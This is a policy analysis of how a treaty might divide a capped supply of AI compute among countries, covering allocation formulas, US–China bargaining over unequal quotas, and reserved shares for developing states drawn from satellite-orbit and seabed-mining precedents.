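
Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, close to the 72 units that the United States holds in the example. Suppose those 72 units counted as five equal claims, one for each company. Alternatively, suppose the United States stayed whole and the four smaller parties joined together in a bloc with a claim of 28. The table shows how much the United States would get from a cap of 50:

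| | Original five parties | American claim split into five | Other four parties merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Equal awards | 22 | 30.7 | 25 |
| Equal losses | 50 | 41.3 | 47 |

Under equal awards, each claimant can receive up to the same maximum, so a party can get more chips by counting as several claimants. The United States would want to count as five, and the smaller parties would lose three units by merging. Under equal losses, each claimant gives up the same amount, so a party wants to count as few claimants as possible. The smaller parties would get nothing separately but three units as a bloc.

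The effect can be extreme when the cap is low. If 20 units were divided by equal awards, the rest of the world would get 4.5 as a single claimant. If it counted as 11 countries with one unit each, it would keep all 11, and the United States would get 2.3.

Negotiators could write down a fixed list of claimants, but they would then argue over the list, for example over whether the European Union counts as one party or 27. O'Neill proved that, given a few basic conditions such as treating equal claims equally, the proportional rule is the only one under which nobody can ever gain by splitting or merging claims. That is probably the best argument for proportional cuts, because a treaty would be sounder if countries could not raise their quotas by reorganising themselves.

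### Exaggerated claims and past losses

The proportional rule does not stop anyone from exaggerating. Under all these rules, a larger claim gets a country at least as much as a smaller one, so owners have a reason to declare broken or imaginary chips. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies claimants who have to spend money to support their claims, where false claims cost at least as much as honest ones because of the risk of penalties.

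The proportional rule guarantees honest claims only if proving a true claim costs nothing and each falsely claimed unit costs at least a full unit. If proving a true claim is expensive, a country might claim less than it has. For chips, proof might also expose commercial secrets if inspectors have to enter a data centre.

Zumer and colleagues identify another rule that works across the widest range of costs. With five claimants, all will claim honestly as long as proof costs no more than 20% of the amount claimed and lying costs at least 80%. But this rule would give the United States 44.4 of the 50 units and China only two. Most governments would find it easier to make proof cheap through a good chip register and strict penalties than to accept that result.

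The parties would also have to repeat the exercise whenever they lowered the cap, and a country that lost heavily the first time might want compensation. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues propose adding each party's past losses to its current claim, applying a standard rule, and then adjusting the result so that no party gets more than it currently claims. Suppose the parties use equal losses in the first round and proportional division in the second, with the same claims and a cap of 50 both times. China loses all 10 of its units in the first round, so its claim rises to 20, while the American claim rises from 72 to 94. In the second round, China gets 6.7 units instead of the 5 it would have got if past losses weren't counted, and the United States gets 31.3 instead of 36.

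All of these methods measure what each party deserves by what it already holds, so they have grandfathering built in. None of them can give India more than its current two units, even though it has 18% of the world's people. Under a cap of 50, the 50/25/25 formula would give India 3.25 units. The United States would get 21.75, almost the same as its 22 under equal awards, but China would get 6.75 instead of 10, and the rest of the world would get about 14 instead of 11.

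## Checking whether rival powers would accept unequal quotas

Under the 50/25/25 formula, the United States would get 43.5 of the 100 illustrative units and China 13.5. Neither government has to accept its quota, and each will compare it with the compute it expects to have, and the dangers it expects to face, without a treaty. Other states matter too, but a cap that the United States and China refused to join would leave out 82 of the 100 units.

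### How large the American lead is

Phillips-Robins and Tan think the current ratio of American to Chinese compute is probably between 9:1 and 12:1. Epoch AI's later estimates put American compute at 72% of the world total and Chinese compute at 10%, a ratio of 7.2:1. Its range for China's holdings is consistent with ratios from about 5:1 to 9:1.

New production is much more lopsided. In a paper published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith cites IFP estimates that put American production in 2026 at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents (the B300 is a recent Nvidia chip) and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000. Many of the American chips go abroad, but if 72% stayed in the United States, the country would still add between 31 and 80 times as much compute as Huawei could supply to China.

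Large chip counts can hide this gap. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest chips in a year, but these would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. American companies also have more money to spend. In written testimony to a House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in one year.

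The American lead would probably grow if China had to rely on its own chips, but it could narrow if Chinese companies bought, rented or smuggled enough foreign ones. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American compute advantage. According to a reply, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he says export controls could move that figure anywhere from 30-fold to 1.7-fold. The US government can therefore partly decide how well China would do without a treaty, which gives it unusual leverage in a negotiation.

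### Splitting the gain from a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed what became the standard rule for predicting a bargain. Suppose an agreement is worth V in total, and that without it the United States would end up with an outcome worth d₁ and China with one worth d₂. If the United States gets x and China gets y, with x + y = V, Nash's rule picks the division that makes (x − d₁)(y − d₂) as large as possible. When value can pass between the two sides one for one, the solution is:

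x = d₁ + ½(V − d₁ − d₂)

China's share has the same form. Each side gets its no-deal outcome plus half the joint gain.

In the illustrative world, the United States and China together hold 82 units, and the proposed treaty would let them keep that total. Each values its quota at one point per unit. Without a treaty they race, and both believe the costs and dangers of racing would destroy a quarter of the value of whatever they held. If the American lead persists, racing would leave the United States with 54 points and China with 7.5. A deal would therefore produce a joint gain of 82 − 61.5 = 20.5 points. Splitting this equally would give each side 10.25 points more than it would get without a deal.

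| Forecast without a deal | Holdings (US / China) | Value after the cost of racing | Bargained quotas | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead persists at 7.2:1 | 72 / 10 | 54 / 7.5 | 64.25 / 17.75 | 3.6:1 |
| Lead narrows to 1.7:1 | 51.6 / 30.4 | 38.7 / 22.8 | 49 / 33 | 1.5:1 |
| Lead grows to 30:1 | 79.4 / 2.6 | 59.5 / 2 | 69.8 / 12.2 | 5.7:1 |

China gets more than its present 10 units under all three forecasts, largely because the rule divides the gain equally between a large party and a small one, which a real negotiation might not do. If the lead persists, both sides gain from any deal that gives China between 7.5 and 28 units. That range includes the 10 units China has under today's 72:10 ratio, so an unequal ratio is at least possible.

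The bigger problem is that the two governments may have different forecasts. If the United States expects its lead to grow, it will want at least 59.5 units. If China expects the lead to narrow, it will want at least 22.8. Together they want 82.3 units, slightly more than the total supply, so no division will satisfy both. But if both thought a race would destroy half the value instead of a quarter, they would accept as little as 39.7 and 15.2 units, leaving 27 to bargain over. How much the two governments fear a race therefore matters at least as much as which formula they use.

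Each side also has a reason to hide that fear. If the lead persists and China convinces the United States that China would lose only a tenth from racing, China's no-deal outcome rises from 7.5 to 9 and its bargained quota rises from 17.75 to 18.5.

### Why China might accept less than parity

China's best reason to accept an unequal ratio is that the alternative could be worse. Japan accepted 10:6 in 1922 because it expected to lose a naval building race. If China had to depend on Huawei for chips, it might make the same calculation, since even a quota of 10 units is almost four times the 2.6 it would hold if the American lead grew to 30:1. A treaty could also make China's supply more secure than it is now, when one American rule can cut it off.

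Side-payments could make up the rest. If the bargaining rule gives China 17.75 units but the quotas stay at 72:10, the United States owes it something worth 7.75 units. At about 202,000 real chips per unit, as before, that is about 1.6 million chips, or roughly $49 billion at 2025 prices for H100s. Congress is unlikely to approve a cash payment that large, and China is short of chips rather than money, so concessions on trade or technology are more plausible.

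### Why an unequal ratio might not hold

The calculation so far assumes that each government cares only about its own compute. If two governments see each other as military rivals, each will also count the other's compute as a loss. If each side subtracts half a point for every unit the other holds, the joint gain from a deal falls from 20.5 to 10.25. If each subtracts a full point, the gain disappears, because anything that helps one side hurts the other equally. A danger that would ruin both countries, such as losing control of an AI system, would still give them a reason to agree.

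Concerns about status could rule out a deal even when a state would gain materially from it. A government can tolerate being behind for years and still refuse to sign a treaty that requires it to stay behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports the commentator Yishan's view that China might accept equality in AI but not a treaty that enshrined American superiority.

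Breakout is also more dangerous when holdings are unequal. If the United States had 72 units and China had 10 when the United States left a treaty, China would need more than two years to reach 72, even if it could grow at the recent world rate of 2.5-fold a year. The United States would be adding compute during that time too. China would therefore rely on American restraint far more than the United States would rely on China's.

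### What nuclear arms control suggests

The 1972 Interim Agreement, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), set unequal limits on the long-range missile launchers of the United States and the Soviet Union. It froze land-based launchers at the number already built or under construction, 1,054 American and about 1,618 Soviet. Including each side's submarine launchers, the totals were about 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet, so the United States accepted 27% fewer than the Soviet Union.

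The Nixon administration could defend this because the United States was ahead in other ways. It had more than twice as many strategic warheads, since it had learned to put several on one missile, and about three times as many heavy bombers, which the agreement did not cover. Some of its allies also had nuclear weapons. The agreement was due to last only five years.

Many senators still disliked it. When Congress approved the agreement, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. In 1974 the two governments agreed in Vladivostok on an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers each. SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but the Senate never ratified, kept the limits equal. Later treaties did too, including New START, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and expired in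 2026.

SALT I shows that a great power can accept a lower limit than its rival for a few years if it has compensating advantages. It is weak evidence that China would accept a 72:10 compute ratio, because the missile ratio was only about 1.4:1 and the side with fewer missiles was technologically ahead. China has less compute and worse chips, so its compensation would have to be something the quotas don't count.

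China's own record is more discouraging. In 2019 and 2020, the first Trump administration pressed it to join nuclear talks with Russia. The Pentagon then put China's stockpile in the low 200s, while the United States had about 3,750 warheads. China refused, and its chief arms-control diplomat, Fu Cong, said it would happily take part if the United States came down to China's level, which he knew would not happen. By 2024, the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads.

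China may have refused the nuclear talks because it will not sign anything that records its inferiority, or because it expected to narrow the gap by staying out, which it did. Inspections would also have exposed more about a small arsenal than about a large one. Both explanations fit the evidence, but the difference matters for compute because China could build warheads without foreign help, while its compute still depends heavily on foreign chips. If it refused because it expected to catch up, a poor forecast for Huawei might make it more willing to accept a compute cap. The forecast would matter much less if its objection was about status.

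### Whether Plan A offers China a real bargain

The argument about Plan A, released in July 2026, has mostly been about this problem. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, the plan would have the United States hold 35% of the world's active compute by 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%.

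Each side would also keep some chips in cold storage, in roughly the proportions that held before the deal: 80% American, 8% Chinese and 12% for the rest. The active data centres would be hostages, placed within the rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Their chips would need regular "continue" messages from the rival government. If one side cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's active compute and would expect to lose its own in return. The stored chips would then restore a ratio of about 10:1 in America's favour.

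China would therefore face a ratio below 2:1 while the deal lasted, but could not keep that ratio if it broke the deal. This cleverly addresses the worry that a generous quota makes a rival stronger later, but it depends on each side actually carrying out the destruction, which Forethought doubts. If the United States cheated, China could retaliate only by accepting the loss of its own data centres and falling far behind again.

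Forethought also objects that Plan A would strengthen China even if the destruction went ahead. The plan makes AI algorithms public, and China would keep what it had learned about them and probably about chip design. Forethought calls this objection "far from decisive", but wants versions of the plan that preserve more of the current balance.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A posted on an online forum, questions whether China would think it needed a deal. The United States is perhaps eight months ahead in AI models, but China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. The critique also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene, the American president and Xi Jinping "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a ban. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing what steps come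 before the last resort.

One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, and that they thought even a loose arrangement with transparency and a credible threat was better than the status quo. The author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it was catching up, but said the United States would then have more reason to. The critic accepted the point about the United States but still thought the lack of procedures would put governments off.

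The reply is right that the side falling behind usually has more to gain, but both sides have to sign a treaty, and terms that appeal to one may put off the other. Dave Friedman makes this objection more directly in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that Washington would be most likely to refuse the terms that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving a decisive American lead as containment. Inspections could show whether the two sides were keeping their promises, but could not make a bad division acceptable to them.

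Friedman reports that Plan A's authors individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Mowshowitz is more hopeful. He thinks there is probably no deal both sides would accept if Yishan is right about China, but that peace agreements often look impossible until the pressure is great enough.

Plan A is also easier for the United States to accept than a cap would be, because it lets total compute grow. Forethought estimates that the world's stock would increase about 10,000-fold by 2040. The American share would fall from 80% to 35%, but the United States would still have roughly 4,000 times as much compute as before. Under a fixed cap, no such growth would make up for a smaller share. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a version that slows AI by restricting the supply of compute,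 and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years. Agreeing on shares would be much harder under that version.

### What the two governments have said

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a ratio for dividing compute under a treaty. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Express Tribune reported that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

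US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in a speech that November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and would set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. None of these measures limits how much compute either country may have.

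Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. EconoTimes reported that Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told an interviewer that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action. He added that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

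The two governments are further apart on chips. The November rule on rented compute came out three days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that chips did not appear in China's account of the talks, and that Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply, and that it was probably many years behind. If China is turning down chips it could buy, it may value independence more than having more chips, which would make a quota of American chips less tempting. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

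### Parity, ratios and concessions

This table uses the illustrative figures to give a rough test of which divisions the two sides might accept. Each government accepts a division if it would do at least as well as it would by racing, again assuming that a race destroys a quarter of the value.

| Division of the 82 units | US / China | The US accepts if it expects its lead to | China accepts if it expects the American lead to |
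|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 41 / 41 | narrow | persist, narrow or grow |
| Fixed at today's ratio | 72 / 10 | persist, narrow or grow | persist or grow |
| Narrowing to 2:1 over ten years (average) | 63.3 / 18.7 | persist, narrow or grow | persist or grow |
| Narrowing to parity over ten years (average) | 56.5 / 25.5 | persist or narrow | persist, narrow or grow |

Parity is the simplest rule to defend and would spare any state the insult of a lower quota. But the United States would have to give up 31 units, and would agree to that only if it thought most of its lead was about to disappear.

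A fixed ratio requires the least from the United States. American proposals for export policy already use one, though they don't seek China's agreement. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest aiming for about 8:1 or 9:1. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, would allow chip exports only while American compute was at least ten times China's. In a treaty, 10:1 would give China about 7.5 of the 82 units, which is no better for China than racing, even if the American lead persists. Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan warn that one wrong estimate could then cause a whole year of orders to be approved or blocked, and that the exported chips would last for years.

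A ratio that narrows on a schedule gives China a reason to stay in the agreement and the United States time to adjust. If the quotas moved in a straight line from 72:10 to 2:1, their averages would be close to the 64.25 and 17.75 that the bargaining rule predicts if the American lead persists. But the United States would get most of its benefit early and make most of its sacrifice late, so a later president could leave just before the largest cuts. China would have to consider that risk before signing.

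The other approach is to leave the quotas unequal and compensate China in some other way. Friedman lists conditional relief from export controls among the smaller steps that could be worthwhile, and recommends starting with limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Selling China newer chips would be easier to reverse than selling it chipmaking machines, because chips wear out and the United States could stop selling replacements if China cheated. China would prefer the machines because it could keep using them after leaving the treaty.

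The United States could make its lead less useful in a breakout by conceding more on verification. It could open more of its data centres to inspectors, or install chips that stop working unless China keeps approving them. China would worry less about a ratio of 72:10 if most of the 72 units would shut down on the day the United States left the agreement. But China would have to trust that American engineers had not secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism, and the United States would have to trust China not to use it in an unrelated dispute.

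## Reserving quotas for states that hold little compute

Even if the United States and China agreed on a ratio, well over 100 countries would still own hardly any AI chips. A formula based mainly on existing holdings would keep them near zero. Negotiators could instead reserve a share of the cap that only those countries may claim. Governments have reserved shares before, for satellites and deep-seabed minerals, but many of the intended countries could not use their shares on their own.

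### What developing states have asked for

Developing states have made four different requests, which diplomats often run together: chips, computing time, money and a vote.

Few states that hold little compute have asked directly for chips. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on building AI capacity, which called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. China, which sponsored the resolution, could cite that language against American export controls. Two months later an advisory body to the UN secretary-general published its own report. According to South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a brief from an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, the advisers warned against letting a few developers govern AI while the people affected had no say.

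Governments have been more specific about computing time. In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, they promised to promote "affordable compute resources" in developing countries and to widen access to models, data and compute. The text, in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, sets no quantities or deadlines for this. Bangladesh went a little further at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), its delegate wanted "concessional pathways" to compute for the least developed countries. That could mean cheap chips or cheap time on chips owned by others.

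UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. In Geneva, Nepal and Botswana backed a global fund. African governments have been more ambitious. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy asked its members to invest in computing infrastructure, and a 2025 summit in Kigali proposed a $60 billion African AI fund.

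At 2025 prices, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s if the fund spent nothing on buildings, power or staff. That is just under half a unit in the illustrative world.

The last request is for a vote on the rules. Pakistan's minister told the Geneva session that the era of "you decide, we receive" should end. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), South Centre asked for an equal voice for the Global South and for a requirement that rich countries transfer technology.

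Many governments have supported these requests in general terms. Delegations from 163 countries attended the Geneva meeting, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that the chairs named computing power among the divides that determine which countries can develop and govern AI. In February, 87 countries, including the United States and China, had endorsed the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). The declaration took note of a charter for spreading access to AI resources, but described it as "voluntary and non-binding".

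China has also started the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) lists closing the AI divide among the organisation's aims but commits nobody to supplying chips. China did pledge 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

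None of these documents contains a request for a fixed share of the world's chips. That makes sense while there is no cap, because a country with enough money can usually buy or rent compute. Under a binding cap, developing states would need permission to hold chips as well as the money to buy them, so they would need a reserved share in the treaty from the start.

States that hold little compute may want the treaty for different reasons from its sponsors, and a government that wants more compute has little reason to join a safety treaty that gives it none. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

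### Guaranteed positions for satellites

A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres above the equator, circles the Earth once a day, so it appears still and a fixed dish can point at it. Good positions in this orbit are scarce because satellites using the same frequencies have to stay some distance apart or their signals interfere.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, mostly handles satellite filings on a first-come, first-served basis. A government files a description of its planned satellite and negotiates with earlier filers whose signals the satellite might disturb. Once the ITU has recorded the satellite, later filers must protect it from interference. A filing lapses if no satellite is using the filed orbital position within seven years.

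This system favoured countries that could already launch satellites. In 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and other equatorial countries issued the Bogotá Declaration, claiming the stretches of orbit above them as national territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national claims in space, but these countries argued that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and so isn't part of outer space. The space powers rejected this, and the equatorial states never managed to enforce their claim.

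Developing countries did better inside the ITU. In 1977 its members drew up a plan for broadcasting satellites that gave countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific their own positions and channels. The Americas got a similar plan in 1983. In 1988 the members added a plan for other communications satellites, now Appendix 30B of the ITU's Radio Regulations. It guarantees every member at least one position and 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction, to serve its own territory. Unlike ordinary filings, these allotments have no seven-year deadline.

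Most of the allotments have never been used for a satellite. Only a few dozen countries have their own communications satellites in geostationary orbit, and many of those countries got their positions through ordinary filings. A satellite and its launch can cost several hundred million dollars, and a small country may have too few customers to pay for them. Bolivia spent roughly $300 million on its first satellite and borrowed most of the money from China.

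Some allotments also lost value while they sat idle. The broadcasting plan let other operators add satellites, and a government that didn't object within four months was generally counted as having agreed. A ministry with few radio engineers could easily miss the notice. Potential interference from the added satellites made some countries' positions nearly useless, and in 2019 the ITU's members gave affected developing countries priority in claiming replacements.

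A reserved compute share could erode in the same way. If the treaty body treated silence as consent when it raised the cap, admitted new members or changed its unit of measurement, the countries with the fewest officials would lose most. Requiring their written agreement to any change that reduced their share would be safer.

### Tonga's rented positions

Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, made money from the orbit without using a guaranteed position. From 1988 it filed for 16 positions under the first-come rule, many more than it could need, and planned to rent them to foreign operators. Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that then carried much of the world's satellite traffic, accused it of speculating. Tonga settled for about six.

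Tongasat, a private company whose main owner was a princess, managed the positions for the government and found tenants. In 1993 an Indonesian operator moved a satellite into one of the positions despite Tonga's claim to it, and the two countries later reached a settlement. China paid Tonga about $50 million in connection with another position, and Tongans went to court over how much of that money the government had passed on to Tongasat.

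Critics fairly complain that Tonga claimed positions only to rent them out. But first-come filing had mostly rewarded countries rich enough to file early, and Tonga used the same procedure they did. The weaker part of the arrangement was that the Tongan public had no guarantee of receiving the rent.

### Two seabed sites of equal value

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, governments declared that seabed minerals beyond national waters are the common heritage of mankind. They also created the International Seabed Authority to license the mining of these minerals, and it opened in Jamaica in 1994.

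An applicant for nodules usually has to propose an area large enough for two mines, split it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and hand over its survey data for both. The Authority reserves one part for developing states or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. The applicant gets a contract for the other. Since the applicant doesn't know which part it will lose, it has no reason to make one better than the other.

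The same idea could help with chips. If a treaty only required manufacturers to sell 5% of their output to poorer countries, they could meet the requirement with whichever chips their main customers wanted least. Instead, each manufacturer could divide every batch into 20 lots, and the treaty body could pick one to go to those countries. Buyers would also need software, technical manuals and repair contracts to make a new cluster work, and these are the equivalent of survey data.

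### The companies behind the sponsors

A private company can mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and in a reserved area the sponsor must be a developing state. In 2011, Nauru, an island country of about 12,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources for a reserved area of roughly 75,000 square kilometres. The company began as a subsidiary of the Canadian firm Nautilus Minerals and now belongs to another Canadian firm, The Metals Company. The Metals Company later bought Tonga Offshore Mining, which Tonga sponsors for a reserved area.

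In another case, UK Seabed Resources, then owned by the American defence company Lockheed Martin, gave up an area to the reserve. A company sponsored by Singapore, which counts as a developing state, obtained part of that area in 2015. UK Seabed Resources held a minority stake in the Singaporean company, so it had an interest in both the area it kept and the area it gave up. China also counts as a developing state, and its state-owned company Minmetals received a reserved area in 2017.

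Nauru's supporters can reply, probably correctly, that it had no ships or capital to explore the seabed alone and that a fee from a foreign company was better than an untouched reserve. Even so, the regime has so far given small states fees and some training rather than a mining industry.

Small states that sponsor companies also take on legal duties. In a 2011 opinion prompted by Nauru's application, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that developing states must generally supervise the companies they sponsor as carefully as rich states do. Otherwise, companies could seek out the state with the weakest rules.

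Nobody has mined the reserved areas commercially. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, but the members missed the deadline and still had no rules at the start of 2026. The Metals Company had meanwhile turned to the United States, which never ratified the convention. President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits in April 2025, and the company's American subsidiary applied for one within days. In January 2026 the US government let applicants request permission to explore and to mine in a single application.

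A company that can mine the seabed under an American permit doesn't need a reserved area or Nauru's sponsorship. A compute reserve would have the same weakness. If the United States left the treaty, American chip companies could go back to selling to the highest bidder, and nobody would be obliged to fill a country's reserved quota.

### What happens to an unused share

Suppose negotiators reserve five of the 100 illustrative units for 100 countries that hold almost no compute, and divide them equally. Each country could then hold 0.05 units, or about 10,100 chips. At H100 prices, it would have to spend about $316 million to fill its quota. Many countries would leave most of their quotas unfilled, at least at first, so the treaty would need a rule for unused shares.

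| Rule for an unused share | Closest precedent | Who benefits while the share is idle |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses and others divide it | Ordinary satellite filings | Countries ready to buy |
| The state keeps it | The 1988 satellite plan | Nobody |
| The state leases it | Tonga's rented positions | The state and its tenant |
| The state banks it for later | None in these two regimes | The state, once it can buy |

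Letting unused quotas lapse keeps scarce permission from going to waste. But if the five units lapsed and the treaty body shared them out in proportion to existing holdings, the United States would receive 3.6 of them. It would also control many of the export licences that poorer countries needed to avoid the lapse. The seabed regime has a milder version of this problem. If the Enterprise does not apply for a reserved area within a set period of at least 15 years, the company that gave up the area may apply for it, provided it offers the Enterprise a joint venture.

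A better rule would pass lapsed shares to other countries eligible for the reserve. The time limit for using a share should also pause whenever a supplier refuses a licence or fails to deliver, so that no government could gain by blocking a sale.

Letting countries bank unused quota is fairer to those that need time to build power stations, but it allows sudden surges. Under a production cap of 25 units a year with 5% reserved, the reserved countries would be entitled to 1.25 units a year. If they bought nothing for three years, they could claim five units in the fourth, a fifth of the world's output that year, and other buyers would have to go without. Letting countries save no more than two years' allowance would limit the surge to 3.75 units, including the current year's. Under a stockpile cap, there is much less to bank because unfilled quota remains available the next year.

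Leasing would probably be the most popular choice. If companies paid, for illustration, $1,000 a year for permission to run one extra chip, each of the 100 countries could earn about $10 million a year without buying anything. A finance minister might well prefer that to borrowing $316 million. But if all of them leased, their own researchers and companies would gain no compute, and the reserve would amount to a cash transfer.

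Leases could also upset the bargain between the largest powers. If the other 95 units were divided in proportion to present holdings, the United States would have 68.4 and China 9.5, keeping the present ratio of 7.2:1. If Chinese companies leased the entire reserve, China would have the use of 14.5 units and the ratio would fall to 4.7:1. If American companies leased it instead, the ratio would rise to 7.7:1. The treaty could let each power's companies lease only in proportion to its quota. This would leave the ratio unchanged but reduce competition among tenants and probably lower the rent.

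The most workable compromise is to allow leases but end them when the chips reach the end of their useful life, after about four years in the illustrative world. A country could then take its share back once it had the electricity and customers to use it. Publishing each contract and paying the rent into the national treasury would help avoid a repeat of the dispute over Tongasat.

### Who may claim the reserve

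The treaty would also have to specify which users a country may sponsor. If a company only had to register in the sponsoring country, an American or Chinese cloud provider could open a subsidiary in Nauru and claim Nauru's quota, much as the mining companies did. Negotiators could instead base eligibility on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, as the US rule on rented compute does.

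That test would keep out most foreign subsidiaries and the companies with the most experience of running large data centres. In many eligible countries, no local company could replace them. Negotiators could allow a foreign operator if users in the host country or other eligible countries get most of the computing time. Inspectors would then have to check who was using the chips, which is harder than checking a company register. For small sites, a yearly audit of customer accounts might be enough.

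Eligibility should not depend on whether a state calls itself developing, because Chinese companies could then draw on the reserve, as Minmetals did with reserved areas of the seabed, even though China holds 10 units. A ceiling on compute per person would exclude the United States but might still admit a populous country with a large total. A ceiling on total holdings, combined with an income test, would exclude China and direct the reserve to countries that can't easily buy quotas.

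A sponsor would also be responsible for what its users did with the chips. In a treaty meant to prevent dangerous AI training, that is a heavier duty than collecting a fee. A small ministry could ask the treaty's inspectors to do the technical work, but it would need the legal power to shut down any site where they found a violation.

### Electricity, money and staff

A quota of 10,100 chips, if filled with H100s, would need about seven megawatts before cooling and other equipment. That is little for a large country but more than Tuvalu's total electricity demand. The money would be harder to find, because if the chips last four years, keeping the whole five-unit reserve full would cost about $7.9 billion a year, more than twice the one-off fund Guterres has proposed.

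Private lenders are unlikely to fund enough compute in the poorest countries. In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the General Assembly, the UN secretary-general sorted countries into five tiers of AI development. He judged that returns in the lowest two tiers are often too low to attract enough private investment, and suggested that these countries start with a small amount of local compute, supplemented by cloud services. He also reported that 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

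Hardware can also arrive before a country is ready to use it. El Salvador gave students and teachers more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets, but its vice-president told the Geneva session that some pupils in mountainous areas played solitaire on theirs because they couldn't get online. Vukosi Marivate, who directs an AI institute at the University of Pretoria, told the same session that African countries should expect many of the people they train to leave, and should plan ways for them to still contribute from abroad.

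These are reasons to attach money and training to a reserved share, but weak reasons to refuse one. Some countries have energy to spare. Oman told the Geneva session that it is planning data-centre hubs of several gigawatts for AI and other high-performance computing, so Oman could soon use chips that Tuvalu could not. A reserve divided equally among countries would give both the same quota, while one divided by readiness would leave out the countries with the fewest resources.

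Negotiators could guarantee every eligible country the same small minimum quota and award the rest of the reserve to countries with a site, a power contract and trained staff. A country that could not use even the minimum could exchange it for computing time on machines elsewhere. It would then avoid the cost of a data center but depend on whoever ran the machines.

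## Giving access through jointly owned computing centres

Negotiators could put part of the capped supply of chips into pooled facilities, which are computing centres that several states own or govern together, and divide the time on them rather than the chips themselves. Unlike a reserved share, a pooled facility lets a country use AI compute without building a power supply or hiring engineers.

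Pooling also lets small countries work on a larger scale. A country with 0.05 of the 100 illustrative units could run about 10,100 chips all year. In a pooled facility, it could instead use its yearly share in 18 days by running a whole unit, about 202,000 chips. Other members could use those chips for the rest of the year.

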